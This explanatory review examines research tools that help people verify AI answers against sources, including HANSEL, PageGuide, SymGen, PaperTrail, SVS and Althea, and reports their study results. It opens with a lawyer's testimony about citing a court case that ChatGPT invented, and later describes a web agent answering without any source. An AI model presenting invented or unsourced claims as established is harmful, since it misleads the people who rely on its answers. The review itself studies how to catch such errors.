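Schwartz testified that he had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He said he assumed that he lacked access to it: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." He also said it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. Castel rejected much of this account, but concluded that Schwartz already knew the full decision couldn't be found when he prepared at least one of the filings that relied on it, and that he kept silent.

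## Interfaces for checking an answer against its sources

A link gives readers access to a source, but they still have to find the relevant sentence, compare it with the claim and, if the two disagree, work out the right answer. Most people don't bother, so several research groups have built interfaces that make evidence easier to find and use.

In interactive verification, readers check an answer by working with the evidence directly, for example by opening a passage, changing a search filter, comparing documents or correcting a value. An ordinary citation gives them only a link or an explanation to read. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) uses the term for checking AI agents that browse the web, but it also fits tools for checking summaries and written answers.

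An interface can make a check faster or more likely to catch an error, but it doesn't necessarily do both.

### One check, with links and with HANSEL

Suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com. The agent takes 14 steps across six pages and answers "10 Ferris St". It correctly applied the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a separate city surrounded by Detroit.

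| | With ordinary links | With HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader opens | Apartments.com, possibly without the agent's settings | Three of the agent's pages, with its settings restored |
| What the reader does first | Enters Detroit, applies the student filter and sorts by price | Looks at the location, filter and sort order, which HANSEL highlights in red |
| How the error comes to light | A cheaper apartment appears at the top of the list | The location box contains "Highland Park" |
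| How the reader gets the right answer | Takes the top result | Changes the location to Detroit on the same page and takes the top result |

With links, the reader has to repeat the whole task. A link straight to the listing for 10 Ferris St could be worse, because the page would confirm the address and rent but could not support the claim that the apartment is the cheapest in Detroit, which depends on a search.

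HANSEL uses the agent's log, which records what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address at each step. A language model receives the question, the answer and the log, and picks out the pages and details that the answer depended on. Software then reopens those pages and repeats the agent's clicks, typing and scrolling. The selection saves a lot of reading, since two researchers who went through 96 logs by hand found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer.

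Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people, who each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four of the answers and had links to the pages the agent visited for the other four. They could read the agent's full log for all eight. People took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it on the tasks they got right, and they found the work easier with HANSEL. Without it, they often repeated the agent's steps in their own browser.

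The effect on accuracy is much less certain. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer 68% of the time with HANSEL and 61% without it, a difference of two answers with 28 trials on each side. Their confidence rose far more, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Some people checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

HANSEL can also show when an answer has no source. In one log, an agent named the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia, and its reasoning included the note "Answering using domain knowledge". The answer may have been right, but HANSEL would have no pages to display for it. The empty display would make the missing source obvious, whereas a link added after the agent had answered could hide it.

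### Getting to the right sentence

A reader checking an answer often needs only a sentence or two from a long page. *PAGEGUIDE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that takes the reader to those sentences. PageGuide numbers every visible element of a page, such as a paragraph, a button or a timetable. For each claim in its answer, the model gives the number of an element and the exact words that support the claim. Clicking a citation scrolls the page to that element and highlights it. If the evidence is in a map or a picture, PageGuide calls the model again to get boxes and arrows to draw on a screenshot. For longer tasks, it saves evidence from each step as the reader moves between pages.

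In the study, 92 students judged eight answers each, with up to three minutes per answer. PageGuide's highlights and references were on for half of the tasks and off for the rest:

| | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 65% | 77% | 73 s | 67 s |
| Correct answers | 71% | 86% | 82 s | 71 s |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 70% | 76 s | 77 s |

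The students confirmed correct answers faster and more often with the highlights. They also caught more wrong answers, but took just as long to do so as without the highlights. This difference in speed makes sense, since one highlighted sentence may be enough to confirm an answer, while a reader who finds no support has to keep looking.

The times in the top row can't be averages of the times below them, because 73 seconds is less than both 82 and 76. The discrepancy hardly matters, since the separate rows imply a saving of about five seconds instead of six. A bigger problem is that without highlights, the students had no references at all. One complained, "I can only see the output". The experiment doesn't establish how much better a highlight is than an ordinary link.

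When the evidence is spread over several sentences, their order also matters. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that *Telos* is an album by a band formed in New York City. One sentence names the band as Forevermore and another gives its home as Indianapolis, which together refute the claim. A third sentence that also attributes the album to Forevermore would add nothing.

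Most earlier systems chose a fixed set of sentences, which could leave out something essential or include too much. Alt and colleagues rank all the sentences instead, so that a reader can stop as soon as the claim is settled. They score a ranking by

1 / (sentences the reader has to read − fewest that could settle the claim + 1)

If the two useful sentences about *Telos* are first and third in the list, the reader has to read three sentences instead of two, and the score is 1/(3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

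A model ranks sentences better if it picks them one at a time and considers those it has already picked, because it can then avoid repetition. This raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.69 to 0.75. The score was 0.94 for claims that one sentence could settle, but 0.51 for those that needed three or more.

Five computer science students then checked 100 claims. They revealed sentences from the ranked list one by one until they were ready to decide, while the older method gave them a fixed selection to decide from. They reached the right verdict on 94% of claims with the ranked list, reading 2.5 sentences on average, and on 74% with the fixed selection, reading 3.9.

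The 20-point gap comes almost entirely from claims that people couldn't decide, which fell from 23% to 5%. Wrong verdicts were rare with both methods, at 1% and 3%. The ranking helped people reach a verdict, partly because they could keep reading when the first few sentences weren't enough. The comparison did little to test whether people can resist a misleading answer.

Stopping early is also risky, because a reader who stops after two sentences that support a claim will miss a tenth that contradicts it. And when no sentence supports or refutes a claim, as with many hallucinations, the reader has to read the whole list to be sure. Alt and colleagues left such claims out of the largest dataset they used, since a ranking can't put sufficient evidence first if there isn't any.

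### Linking a value to its data

An earlier design, SymGen, links single words and numbers to their evidence. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents it for answers based on structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. Instead of "Portland", the model writes a placeholder for the field that contains the visiting team's city, and software then fills in the value from the data. Readers can hover over the word to see which field it came from.

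If the model writes normally and a search matches its values to the data afterwards, many links are wrong because a box score contains the same number many times. For example, "30" could be one player's points or another's minutes. On reports of 20 games, searching for matches linked values to the right field only 35–46% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the reports. SymGen's links were right more than 99% of the time. Its placeholders can also be part of a calculation, so a reader can trace a total back to the two figures the model added.

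In a human study, SymGen's links cut the average checking time by 20%. Quality fell somewhat, since the basketball reports resembled human-written ones slightly less than ordinary output did. The model can also write words without a placeholder, so a report might copy both teams' scores exactly but wrongly call the game close. SymGen also needs the data to be correct and to have labelled fields, which most web pages don't have.

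### Finding omissions and contradictions

Citations don't show what an answer left out. PaperTrail, the tool that lowered researchers' trust in an AI without changing how much they relied on it, was designed partly to solve this problem. Martin-Boyle and colleagues used a language model to extract the claims from a set of scientific papers in advance. When someone asks a question, PaperTrail splits the answer into claims and matches them with relevant claims from the papers. Teal cards show the matched claims and red cards show the omitted ones, each with its evidence. A bar at the top shows the share of relevant claims that the answer covers.

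The 26 participants, who worked in research roles at NASA, edited two AI-written drafts about plans for Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary sentence-level citations for the other. Average trust in the AI was 3.7 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.2 with the citations. On a scale where 1 means the draft was left unchanged, the edited drafts averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the citations.

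Several things may explain why lower trust didn't lead to more editing. Participants had about 20 minutes per draft, and a new question took around 90 seconds to answer, although prepared questions had instant answers. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because delays had kept them from engaging with the tool, so the remaining ratings may be too favourable.

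The measure of reliance is also crude because it counts changed words rather than corrected errors. Someone who checked every claim and found the draft accurate would score 1, as would someone who never read it. The result is good evidence that warier readers don't necessarily edit more, but it doesn't show whether PaperTrail made the final texts more accurate.

Summary Verification Space (SVS), presented in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), extends this kind of matching to large collections of documents. A language model labels each claim in a summary as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence, and SVS colours each sentence according to its mix of labels. For example, one summary sentence says that Hurricane Harvey grew stronger over unusually warm water and reached Texas as a Category 5 storm. The sources support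 the part about the water but list the storm as Category 4, so the sentence is partly green and partly red. Clicking on a claim shows the passages behind its label.

SVS also arranges the documents on a large canvas. In one layout, the most relevant documents are furthest left, and each document's vertical position matches the part of the summary it relates to. Another layout groups similar documents. In one collection of 60 business and science articles, this layout revealed a group of 26 articles on dark matter and high-speed engines that the summary had largely omitted. A reader checking the summary sentence by sentence would have had no reason to look for them.

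Xu and colleagues had 18 people complete ten tasks with each layout and with a plain list. On average, they got 8.6 right with either layout and 6.3 with the list. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions about topics and relevant documents. The layouts made little difference when people had to find a contradicted or unsupported claim. All three versions had the same coloured labels, so people could presumably find such claims by colour wherever the documents were. The experiment therefore didn't test the labels, which come from a software checker and can include false alarms.

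### Learning to check without the tool

People won't always have a checking tool available, so it matters whether using one teaches them anything. Althea, a fact-checking assistant, lets readers examine a claim by looking at the source's record, earlier fact-checks, evidence on smaller questions, or the best arguments on each side. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) compared people who used this guided version with people who got only a verdict and its sources, and with a third group who saw unrelated news. They later added a fourth group, who checked claims on their own with any websites or tools they liked.

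The experiment began with 961 people, of whom 601 returned about ten days later. At the follow-up they judged five claims that were new to them, without Althea:

| | Accuracy straight after the session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict | 84% | 61% |
| Althea's guided steps | 84% | 59% |
| Own search | 73% | 77% |
| Unrelated news | 59% | 61% |

Both versions of Althea helped people a great deal at first, but people who had used either version were no better at judging new claims than people who had read unrelated news. This is the study's most reliable result because the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two versions or to the unrelated news. Even on claims Althea had already helped people judge, their accuracy fell from about 85% to 58%.

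Churina and colleagues conclude that immediate accuracy trades off against learning, since only the people who searched for themselves did well later. The evidence about learning is weaker. The fourth group joined separately, and only 46% of its members returned, compared with 67–75% of the others. Those who returned had scored about 76% in the first session, close to the whole group's 73%, but they may have been more motivated. The study also didn't record how they reached their answers, so some may have looked up the new claims.

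The guided group may have kept some useful habits. Churina and colleagues report that its use of checking strategies persisted, but their measure counts any change between the sessions, up or down, so it isn't good evidence of persistence. In any case, those habits didn't make the group more accurate. Lasting effects hardly matter to someone who has to decide today whether a claim is true, and Althea's verdict would be the better choice for that person. A school would probably do better to have its students search for themselves at least some of the time.

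### Comparing time, detection and trust

The tools had different effects on different outcomes, and each study compared its tool with something else:

| | People | Compared with | Time or reading | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Trust or confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANSEL | 14 | Links and a log | 168 → 130 s | 61% → 68% | Confidence 4.8 → 6.1 |
| PageGuide | 92 | No references | 73 → 67 s | 60% → 70% | – |
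| Evidence ranking | 5 | A fixed selection | 3.9 → 2.5 sentences | – | – |
| PaperTrail | 26 | Sentence citations | – | – | Trust 4.2 → 3.7, confidence 4.3 → 4.1 |
| SVS (documents arranged by summary) | 18 | A plain list | 12.3 → 8.2 minutes for ten tasks | – | Confidence 5.6 → 6.3 |

HANSEL saved the most time per answer, apparently because the alternative was to repeat an agent's whole search. PageGuide has the best evidence on catching errors, though even with its highlights people misjudged 30% of the wrong answers. People's confidence in their answers rose with HANSEL and SVS, while their confidence in the drafts they edited with PaperTrail hardly changed. Accuracy also rose with SVS, but the gain with HANSEL was small enough to be chance, so the extra confidence there may not have been justified.

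Some of the benefit may come from the interactive format itself. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to find mistakes in solutions to school maths problems. People who read ordinary text were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 80.6% for those who could go through a solution step by step and 85.6% for those who saw it as a diagram of linked quantities. These readers could do the sums themselves and needed no source. Breaking an answer into steps seems to help people check its reasoning, but it wouldn't help them check a fact they don't know.

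HANSEL makes more answers worth checking, such as apartment recommendations. Suppose again that an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. In the HANSEL study, a check with links took 168 seconds and corrected 61% of errors, so it would save time on average only if acting on a wrong answer wasted more than about 46 minutes (168/(0.1 × 0.61) seconds). With HANSEL, the threshold falls to about 32 minutes, mostly because the check is faster.

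These estimates also depend on people checking as carefully at home as they did in the study. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher watched every HANSEL session and that participants knew they had to submit correct answers. In both the HANSEL and PageGuide studies, half of the answers were wrong, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Someone whose chatbot is right nine times out of ten would probably look less closely, and might not open the tool at all. Even straight after the PageGuide study, only about two thirds of the students said they would prefer to use PageGuide in future, although most had found it helpful.

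### When highlights mislead

Highlighting one passage draws attention away from the rest of the page. If the highlighted sentence says that a drug worked in a trial, a reader may miss the next sentence, which says that it worked only in adults. Because the reader has seen real evidence in the source, the mistake may be harder to correct than if they had never looked. Wrong explanations from ChatGPT had a similar effect in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

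In most of these tools, a language model chooses what to highlight, and its choices are often wrong. Nguyen and colleagues compared PageGuide's evidence with passages that people had marked as support. For questions about a single page, 70% of the evidence matched, but for tasks across several pages, only 47% did. HANSEL did better, and 84% of the details it highlighted were valid. Some of the others weren't on the page, because the model had treated its own reasoning as the page's content.

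Missing evidence is harder to notice than a bad highlight. HANSEL found 86% of the pages that mattered. If an answer depends on two pages and the misses are independent, at least one page will be missing about 26% of the time. A reader would notice if the display were empty, but a display with only one of the two pages would look complete.

Researchers could measure the harm from misleading highlights by giving people the same wrong answer with accurate highlights, misleading highlights or none. The PageGuide and HANSEL studies varied whether the answer was right, but not whether the highlights were accurate. Their results are averages over whatever the software marked, so a tool could help people on most answers and still make them worse at catching errors when its highlights are wrong.
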